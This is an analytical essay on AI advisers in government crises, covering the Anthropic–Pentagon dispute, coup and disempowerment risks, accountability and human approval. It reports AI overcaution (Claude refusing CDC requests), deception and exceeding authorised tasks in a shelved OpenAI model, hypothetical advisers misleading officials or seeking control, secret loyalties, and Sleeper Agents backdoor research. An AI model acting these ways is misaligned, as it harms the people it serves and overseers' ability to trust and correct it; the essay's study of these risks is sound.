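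American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a person's decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, Pentagon officials demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

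Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The government's main argument was about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

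This argument is strongest in a crisis. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but he identified no step the company took to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

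### The ban and the strikes on Iran

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government technology. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

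At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Within hours of President Trump's ban on Anthropic, the United States used the company's AI model, Claude, in a major air attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). People familiar with the matter said that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The command declined to comment on specific systems. The ban's phase-out period allowed this use, so the military was not defying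 the president. But the episode shows how far an armed force can come to depend on a supplier that its own leaders regard as a threat.

Replacing Claude took longer than planned. The six months ended in late August, but Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was still under way. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in mid-October that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations. Sankar should know, because Palantir operates Maven, but he also has a reason to reassure the Pentagon, his customer.

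If he is right, a supplier's power to withdraw is limited, since a large buyer can find another supplier in about seven months. A city whose supplier cut it off during a flood could not wait that long. Anthropic did not do this, and it could not have switched off the copies the military already had, but it could have declined to supply better ones. Claude models do not receive updates like ordinary software, so each improvement requires a complete new model from the company.

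### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The results conflict:

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Risk defined in the law | Sabotage by "an adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: for Anthropic | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
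| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026: for the government, by two votes to one |
| View of Claude | No riskier than any other "black box" AI model | Built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once |
| Reason for the ban | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had secret access to deployed models. It had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the two restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation,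 Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) had noted in March that the government had never applied this label to a domestic company.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Two of the three judges upheld the ban in September. They reasoned in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

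The courts' findings about Claude can both be true, because a company that cannot alter a model after delivery can still have trained it beforehand to refuse certain tasks. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice. A similar refusal during an outbreak could still delay a health agency's urgent work.

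The judges disagreed most sharply about motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that under the majority's reading a supplier can be a risk even if it means no harm and hides nothing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

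Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the government could now punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. It was still pending in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, writing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

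Anthropic openly refused two uses of its model. No developer is known to have secretly changed its model's advice during a war, though that remains a fear. A court would find secret changes much harder to deal with than Anthropic's restrictions, which were written in a contract that both sides could read.

### The leader

During the dispute, the president abruptly cut officials off from an AI system. The office that manages the federal workforce blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury and the departments of health and veterans' affairs followed within days. On 2 March, the health department told its staff to work out which of their activities depended on Claude and look for alternatives. If any of these agencies had been relying on Claude in an emergency, they would have lost it for reasons unrelated to the emergency.

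A leader could also keep an AI adviser and deny it to everyone else. Trump's reported conversation with Grok shows how easily a president can consult one in private. A president who reserved the best system for a few aides could overrule ministers who had no comparable analysis of their own. Developers, rather than leaders, already ration the strongest models to some extent. In April 2026 Anthropic deployed a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work and gave government partners access to it. Anthropic had good reasons to be cautious, but this meant that a company decided who got the strongest tools first.

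Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a far more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI more capable than people could remove this check. A head of government might replace staff and troops with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company might build systems that have a secret loyalty, pass every test and later take part in a coup. A small group with sole access to AI that is superhuman at planning, persuasion and hacking might use it to gain power until nobody could resist.

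An unlawful emergency order is more likely to be carried out if it depends on fewer people. Suppose an order needs 20 officials and commanders to carry it out, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 12%. If AI does the work of 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three comply is 73%. In reality, people watch one another, so one refusal may encourage more, or fear may make everyone comply.

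In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and parliament voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court later wrote that lawmakers could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly. Machines built to obey the president would have carried out his orders without that reluctance.

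No leader has machines that can surround a parliament, so a president who wants to do so still needs thousands of armed people. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup without them is possible today. But an AI adviser can already do some of the preparation, such as drafting decrees and legal arguments. A plotter used to need trusted staff for this, and any of them might have warned a journalist or a judge.

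Another reply is that the leader's opponents will have AI too. Parliaments, courts and provincial governments could use it to spot an unlawful plan and organise against it. Davidson and colleagues think developers and governments should deliberately protect this balance. They want developers to share powerful systems with several groups, forbid their use for coups and check them for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several suppliers. But wider access is also risky, because a model that helps a parliament defend its computers may also help a criminal attack a hospital's.

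The hardest disagreement is about whether an AI system should be able to refuse a leader's order. A model trained to refuse help with a coup would restore part of the check that human officials provide. But the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic also applies here, because a private company would have decided in advance what an elected president may do. A contract for "all lawful uses" does not resolve this disagreement, because in a crisis the leader who wants to act is often the first to say what is lawful, and courts respond later. Anthropic won its first ruling four weeks after Trump's order and the main one after six months, but the most dangerous part of an emergency may last only days.

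### An outsider

An intruder could do harm with one convincing falsehood at the right moment, without lasting control of the AI adviser. The false report about the Chinese ship was an honest mistake, and it still nearly led to a boarding. A hostile government able to plant such a report would choose the ship and the timing.

Outsiders might corrupt the adviser's data, hide instructions in documents that it reads, or interfere with its training. Interference with training is the hardest to detect. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and code with hidden flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment shows that a hidden trigger can survive safety training, but not how easily an outsider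 could plant one. The finding also makes it more plausible that a model could have the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear.

Before the Pentagon approved a new Claude model, its own staff and outside cloud companies tested the model's security and its answers to realistic requests. Such tests help find ordinary faults, but they may miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. Officials can make tampering harder by keeping the original evidence within reach, as those who stopped the boarding did, because an intruder would then have to alter both the adviser's answer and the material people use to check it.

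### The system itself

A model can also depart from its users' wishes without anyone tampering with it. Both sides in the California case accepted that language models sometimes give responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is fair, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

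Newer models still have this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

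The tests worked in this case, and no emergency office received the model. But the company that made the decision would have profited from the release, and a model that behaved well only during tests might have passed. The shelved release is evidence that developers still produce models with unwanted tendencies, but only weak evidence of anything like a planned takeover, because deceiving people in some tests is very different from seeking power.

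An AI adviser with aims of its own could mislead officials by leaving out an option or exaggerating a danger, even though it could not give orders. It could also recommend that they give it direct control of the floodgates, claiming there is no time to wait for a person. All of this would look like ordinary advice. Refusing to hand over the controls is one of the more practical safeguards because officials can do it without knowing the adviser's motives.

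Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a sudden takeover. In their view, governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it has to take some notice of what they want. If AI takes over more of this work, the state will need its citizens less and may slowly stop responding to them. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system is hostile or deceptive, because an agency or country that insists on slower human work may fall behind.

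In a flood, a government that needs volunteers to fill sandbags and residents to follow evacuation orders has a strong reason to keep their trust. It would have less reason if machines built the flood defences and an AI adviser made plans that worked whether or not residents cooperated.

The argument is difficult to test because each step may look sensible and the worst effects lie in the future. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their rulers need less tax from their citizens. Some of these countries are harsh autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect citizens whose labour matters less to the state. The comparison is limited because AI, unlike oil, could also advise ministers and do the work of the civil service.

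### Sorting the scenarios

*AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe such different dangers that a government could easily prepare for one and miss the other. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, try to prevent this by choosing scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood. They sort scenarios of power concentration by three yes-or-no questions. Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use the AI for this purpose? Does a person approve the decisive action, or does the AI carry it out alone? The answers give eight combinations, shown here with invented examples:

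| Intended | Authorised | Decisive action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Person approves | A president lawfully reserves the best adviser for a few aides |
| Yes | Yes | AI acts alone | Under an emergency law, a system freezes the bank accounts of a leader's opponents |
| Yes | No | Person approves | A developer's employee secretly slants the advice, and ministers follow it |
| Yes | No | AI acts alone | An intruder uses an acting system to lock officials out |
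| No | Yes | Person approves | Every ministry comes to approve whatever the same adviser recommends |
| No | Yes | AI acts alone | Agencies hand over so many routine decisions that they cannot take them back |
| No | No | Person approves | Staff consult an unapproved chatbot, and its ideas end up in Cabinet decisions |
| No | No | AI acts alone | An AI agent exceeds its permissions to finish a task and gains control of other systems |

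Looking only for bad actors would miss half of the combinations in the classification. The question about authority is also hard to answer with a simple yes or no. In the Anthropic dispute, two courts applying different laws reached opposite conclusions about whether Hegseth had acted lawfully.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise in time. They put it at 57% for power concentration and 62% for loss of control over AI, compared with 38% for biological threats involving AI and 36% for cyber threats. They call these numbers illustrative because they had rated only 13 of 65 possible government capabilities, each at most twice. The order is still plausible, because governments already have laboratories and cybersecurity teams, but few have an office that would notice a leader or a company gaining control through an AI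 adviser.

The method suits sudden events better than slow ones. Where possible, the researchers chose scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because these show when a crisis begins and where a government could step in. Gradual disempowerment may have no clear trigger or tangible harm. In "Winning the AGI Race", one of their scenarios of power concentration, none of the capabilities they had rated was indispensable. They suggest that their list of capabilities may be incomplete, or that an emergency response may be the wrong way to address such a problem.

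The ratings also assume a government that acts in good faith. This makes sense for a cyberattack, but in some of the worst power-concentration scenarios the government's own leader is the threat. The power to cut an AI system off from its computers could stop a system that had escaped control, but a leader planning a coup could also use it to shut down the AI advisers of parliament and the courts.

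## Who answers for a decision made on AI advice?

Parliaments and courts can restrain a leader during a crisis and demand an explanation afterwards. AI advice can weaken the four conditions that make this later scrutiny work: someone has a duty to explain the decision, and an institution can question that person, check the explanation against a record, and impose consequences.

Suppose a mayor follows an AI adviser's recommendation to evacuate the riverside district last, and 40 people drown there. When investigators ask her why, she can truthfully say that the adviser recommended it and she had no time to look into it. That explains why she trusted the adviser, but not why the riverside district came last. Investigators can also ask the adviser, but a language model generates this answer the same way it generates any other, so the explanation may be plausible yet have little to do with what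 produced the recommendation.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes a similar objection in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), writing that there is no reason to believe the sources a chatbot names are the ones behind its answer. This is less of a problem for systems such as AISHA, which retrieve documents before they answer. A log can list the documents the model was given, though not how much each one affected the answer.

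Human advisers also make up reasons after the fact. But an inquiry can compare their account with their emails and their colleagues' memories, and an adviser who lies may lose their career. Nobody can punish a language model; its developer can withdraw it, but would probably do that anyway once a better one was ready. Only people can therefore face consequences, and it is often hard to say which people.

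### Too many people, or nobody, or the wrong person

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called one version of this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. He prefers to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly.

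In the mayor's case, a clerk may have entered the wrong number of residents, an engineer may have hidden a warning about old data, and an aide may have cut a doubtful paragraph from the briefing. Thompson's approach works quite well here, because the inquiry can examine each of them separately, and finding the clerk careless does not excuse the aide. AI makes the approach harder to apply, because some of the people who shaped the advice work for a developer, perhaps in another country, and a city council cannot summon them. More people can also say honestly that they didn't know what the system would do, though this excuses only those who could not reasonably have found out.

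In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. We hold people responsible for a machine if they understand it and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. It would be unfair to blame them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

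An AI adviser leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than a machine that acts alone, because a person still decides. Most language models also stay the same while people use them, so a government can test the version it will rely on. Buyers can't predict every mistake a language model will make, but they should know that it sometimes invents facts, so they are still responsible for how they use it. Similarly, a dog's owner is responsible for letting it loose in a playground, even though they can't predict whom it will bite.

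The remaining gap in responsibility covers mistakes that no reasonable test would have found. We don't usually blame anyone for such accidents, but when a person makes the mistake, we can at least examine whether they were careless. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission could ask this about Ze'ira and call for his removal. If an AI adviser misjudges a threat just as badly, no person made the failed judgement, so a commission can't ask the same question about it.

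The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. In 2019 she described the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to the machine takes the blame, which protects the machine's makers and the organisation that installed it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where a valve had stuck open but the control panel suggested it had closed, because the panel registered only the signal to close. The operators got much of the blame for misreading a badly designed panel.

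In a crisis, the crumple zone could be a duty officer who had seconds to accept a recommendation. It could also be the analyst whose chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, although people far above him had failed to set a common standard for checking such tools. Elish's cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Blame can also shift from people to software, as may have happened when a Pentagon review reportedly partly blamed AI for the Iranian school strike. Blaming software may suit an organisation because nobody has to resign.

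### When the official who relied on the system is responsible

One reply to these arguments is that officials are responsible because they chose to rely on the AI. Many Israelis reasoned this way about their ministers in 1974. The Agranat Commission did not call for the removal of ministers, who had relied on the only assessment available, but Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned under public pressure less than two weeks after its report. Although ministers could not have produced a better assessment in a few hours, their governments had had years to create a second source.

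An official is responsible for a decision made on AI advice if she could have refused the advice, could have learned about the system's weaknesses and had some means of checking it. She is also responsible if she lacked those means because of her own earlier choices. A governor who dismissed her analysts and bought an AI adviser without testing it can't excuse her decision by saying she had nobody to ask during a crisis, because her responsibility began when she bought the system.

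A small-town mayor who never had analysts has a much better excuse for relying on AI advice than an official who had them. A state government that gave the town a chatbot instead of a duty officer should answer for that choice. The argument that people are responsible for choosing to rely on AI is weakest for a soldier who is ordered to use a system and given ten seconds to review each recommendation, because someone else chose the system and set the time limit.

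Officials who act on AI advice should have to explain their decisions, even if they have a good excuse, and saying that the computer recommended it should not be enough. A minister who can show that she had the system tested, asked for objections and understood the risk may deserve no punishment, even if the advice was wrong.

### The people in between

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) notes that people commonly blame an AI system's failure on either a "design fault" or "user error". It calls for more attention to integrators, the people who fit a system into an existing organisation. They tell developers what users need and users what the output means. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a flood agency also needs people to do this work.

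Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for the same location, which helped American codebreakers work out that it planned to attack Midway. Better training might have led the users to vary their codewords. With an AI adviser, an integrator might decide how prominently a warning about old data appears, or whether an official sees one recommendation or three. Users can make these choices harder. When the American military tried out planning tools in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer options.

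Integrators may know about a fault but have little power to fix it. A general or minister can overrule them, and can fire those who work as outside consultants, so some will keep quiet. That would make them likely to end up in the crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they did not control. Müller and colleagues want mandatory training for integrators, minimum standards for the job, regular discussions with users, and contracts and status that match the job's importance, but they offer no evidence that these measures prevent bad decisions. An inquiry that knows about integrators will still call more of the right witnesses.

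The paper also explains why an inquiry often can't judge AI advice by its results. An inquiry can tell that a code failed if the enemy read the messages. But if a government attacks first because its AI adviser interpreted troop movements as preparation for war, nobody will ever know whether the other side would have attacked. The inquiry therefore needs records to judge how officials reached the decision.

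### What a record must contain

A usable record has six parts. In August 2026 the American archives service told federal agencies which AI materials they have to keep, in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (National Archives, 2026). The guidance covers some of the six parts better than others:

| What to keep | What an inquiry can learn from it | Position under the guidance |
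|---|---|---|
| The question | Whether the wording invited a particular answer | Likely a record if staff save it in an agency system and share it or use it officially |
| The data | Whether the adviser had old or false information | Likely not a record if the government doesn't own the data |
| The model version | Which system to test | Commercial software such as ChatGPT is likely not a record, but paperwork about buying and running it is |
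| The answer | What the adviser recommended, and how confidently | Likely a record if staff save it in an agency system and use it officially |
| The alternatives | Which other options officials saw | Answers that nobody acts on are likely not records |
| The reasons for the choice | Whether a person weighed the advice | Agencies must document substantive decisions, including spoken ones |

Records rules give the least protection to the AI answers that an official did not act on. Suppose an official asks a chatbot five times whether an air strike is safe, gets four warnings and one reassurance, and acts on the reassurance. The agency might treat the four warnings as unused research and delete them. Agencies may also destroy some material as soon as they have used it to create a later document, and each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record. An inquiry could therefore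 find only the answer that supported the official's decision.

A government could keep all its employees' exchanges with AI advisers from the day an emergency begins, since a crisis is short and storing text is cheap. Outside an emergency, there is little point in keeping every trivial question from millions of employees.

A full record would let investigators repeat the original question under the same conditions, which they can't do with a human adviser. An inquiry could not recreate the conditions in which Ze'ira gave his advice in October 1973, but it could give the same model the same question and data 100 times. If in 95 runs the model recommended evacuating the riverside district last, the mayor received its usual advice. If it did so in only five, she received a rare answer by chance, and asking a second time would probably have exposed the problem. Investigators could also change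 one fact at a time and see whether the recommendation changed, which would be more informative than the model's own explanation. These tests are possible only if the developer keeps the old version of the model, so a government should require that in the contract.

### The demand for President Trump's chats

The Federal Records Act covers agencies, while the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the president and his close staff. On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the top Democrats on two committees of the House of Representatives, invoked the latter in a letter to President Trump about his reported conversation with Grok. They argued that any questions he or his staff had put to chatbots as part of their official duties, along with the answers, belong to the United States and must be preserved (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

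Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted Grok, but not Congress, about Venezuela. They warned that unsecured chatbots could expose secrets and that a chatbot's owner could manipulate its answers. They asked for a briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). They also cited the Chinese ship and the Iranian school, but neither case establishes a role for Grok, as AFP points out in *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026). The same report says a White House official told Politico in reply that the administration preserves all records required by law.

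But on 1 April the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. Lucas (2026) reports in *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* that a White House spokeswoman still promised "a rigorous records retention program" a week later, though a president can go back on that promise.

In May a federal judge, John Bates, found the Presidential Records Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to obey it. His order does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. The order therefore requires aides, but not the president, to keep any exchange with a chatbot about an invasion. The Act also exempts purely private records. Trump might claim that exemption for questions about his legacy, but he could hardly claim it for a question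 about capturing a foreign president.

The administration appealed. Its lawyers were due to argue in October that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the judges pressed the lawyers hard on the limits of such a power.

The administration also says the Act burdens the president and discourages candid advice. Twenty-five former senior national security officials, who served presidents of both parties, told the court that in their experience it does neither. As American Oversight reports in *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026), they added that a new president needs these records because they contain the only notes of some conversations with foreign leaders. Keeping records would not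 make an AI adviser less candid, but a president who expects historians to read his questions might ask fewer of them, or use someone else's phone to keep them out of the record.

### A network of institutions, and its limits

Bryson doubts that any single check will be enough. When asked how anyone can tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant is still in control, she said there is no simple way to monitor for good use. She thinks that the more powerful people are, the more they need to be part of a network that holds them to account.

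The dispute over the chats partly shows how such a network operates. Journalists found out about the conversation, members of Congress demanded the records, historians and watchdogs had already sued over the Act, and a judge had ordered White House staff to obey it. None of them could have done all of this alone. But the process was slow, and the letter came ten months after the conversation with Grok. Raskin and Garcia also belonged to the minority party, which can ask for documents but normally can't issue a subpoena on its own.

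Bryson also suggests asking several independent models, preferably from different countries. This could help a leader spot weak advice, though models share many errors. Asking more models does little for accountability, because none of them can compel the leader to answer questions about the decision.

Secrecy limits every part of this network. Some of it is justified, because an enemy could learn a lot from what a government asked its AI adviser. But even records that survive may come out too late to matter. The public can't request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office, and the president can keep some categories closed for up to 12 years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his records will open to requests in 2034 at the earliest, and the most sensitive material could stay closed until 2041. The Justice Department has also been slow to handle some freedom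 of information requests, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). Closed committee hearings can fill part of the gap if someone has kept the records.

Emergency laws can weaken review further. In April 2020 Scotland gave public bodies 60 working days instead of 20 to answer information requests, and reversed the change within weeks. Many American states also protect emergency workers from lawsuits unless they were grossly negligent or did harm deliberately. This protection is useful because people who fear a lawsuit may hesitate to act. But following the recommendation of an officially approved AI system would seldom look grossly negligent, so these laws could protect even officials who didn't check the recommendation at all.

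### Suing the developer

If officials are protected, the victims may try to sue the company that built the adviser. This should become easier in the European Union for products sold after 9 December 2026, when new rules on defective products take effect. Software will count as a product, and injured people won't have to prove that its maker was careless. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under ordinary fault-based rules.

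It is less clear whether bad advice makes a product defective. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of an AI adviser could likewise argue that recommending a fatal evacuation route did not make its product defective. The victims' lawyers would reply that the fault lay in the software that produced the route.

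The United States has no general federal law on the question. One Senate bill from 2025 would let people sue AI developers over defective products. Another from that year would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, as long as the developers publish enough about how the systems work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for the judgement. This is much the same argument as the one about officials, and it has the same weakness if the user has no time to check the advice.

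Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the responsibility gap may remain a philosophical problem.

Companies that supply the American military have extra legal protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about. This rule is harder to apply to a general AI adviser than to a helicopter, because no specification sets out how a language model should answer every question in a war.

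Liability would give developers a reason to find faults before a crisis. It could also make an adviser so cautious that it never names an evacuation route, or lead companies not to sell to emergency services. Liability also suits some uses badly. Anthropic cannot see or alter the copies of Claude on the military's own systems, so only the government can answer for what people did with the model, though Anthropic can answer for how it trained it.

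## Does human approval keep people in control?

Human approval is a rule that a person must confirm an AI adviser's recommendation before it takes effect. It is meant to prevent harm, whereas inquiries and lawsuits come afterward. The rule is easy to write down and leaves formal authority with people, but whether they keep any real authority depends on the conditions in which they approve.

### What an approver needs

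Suppose an AI adviser makes 120 recommendations an hour during a flood, such as which roads to close and where to send boats, and three officers share the job of approving them. Each officer gets 40 an hour, or 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, they can check 30 an hour and have to take the other 90 on trust. Checking them all would take 12 officers.

Officers also need information that did not come from the adviser. In Minab, more time with the same target database would not have revealed the school. They need relevant expertise too, because a police officer may not know how much water a levee can hold.

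Officers must have the power to refuse, and refusing is only practical if they have another plan. They also need to know that it won't damage their careers. An officer may take all the blame for rejecting good advice but can blame the machine after accepting bad advice. Screen design can also discourage refusal. If accepting takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation, tired officers will probably accept more often.

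An officer who lacks any of these things can still give approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approval is a formality, a system is more autonomous in practice than its policy describes.

### How well people catch AI errors

In an influential paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight required of them. He argued that the policies also create a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A government would have to do this before a crisis, since there is no time during one.

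*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, an AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

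Whether people with an AI's help did better than either alone depended largely on who was better at the task. In one experiment, an AI classified 73% of bird pictures correctly and people classified 81%, while people with the AI's help reached 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55%, and people with the AI's help scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

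If this pattern holds, human approval will reduce accuracy more often as AI improves. But these averages don't give special weight to a disastrous error. An approver who makes several routine decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if she stops troops from boarding the wrong ship.

People and AI can also do better together than separately when neither makes the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because they made different kinds of error. This is good evidence for combining human and machine judgements, but weaker evidence for human approval, because the person approving starts from the machine's answer.

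*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. Those with more professional experience relied on it less.

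Military training may also help people resist wrong advice from AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education.

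West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the study did not test the effect of that training, and the public had taken the test three years before the cadets. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The difference in test results remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for this gap in skill.

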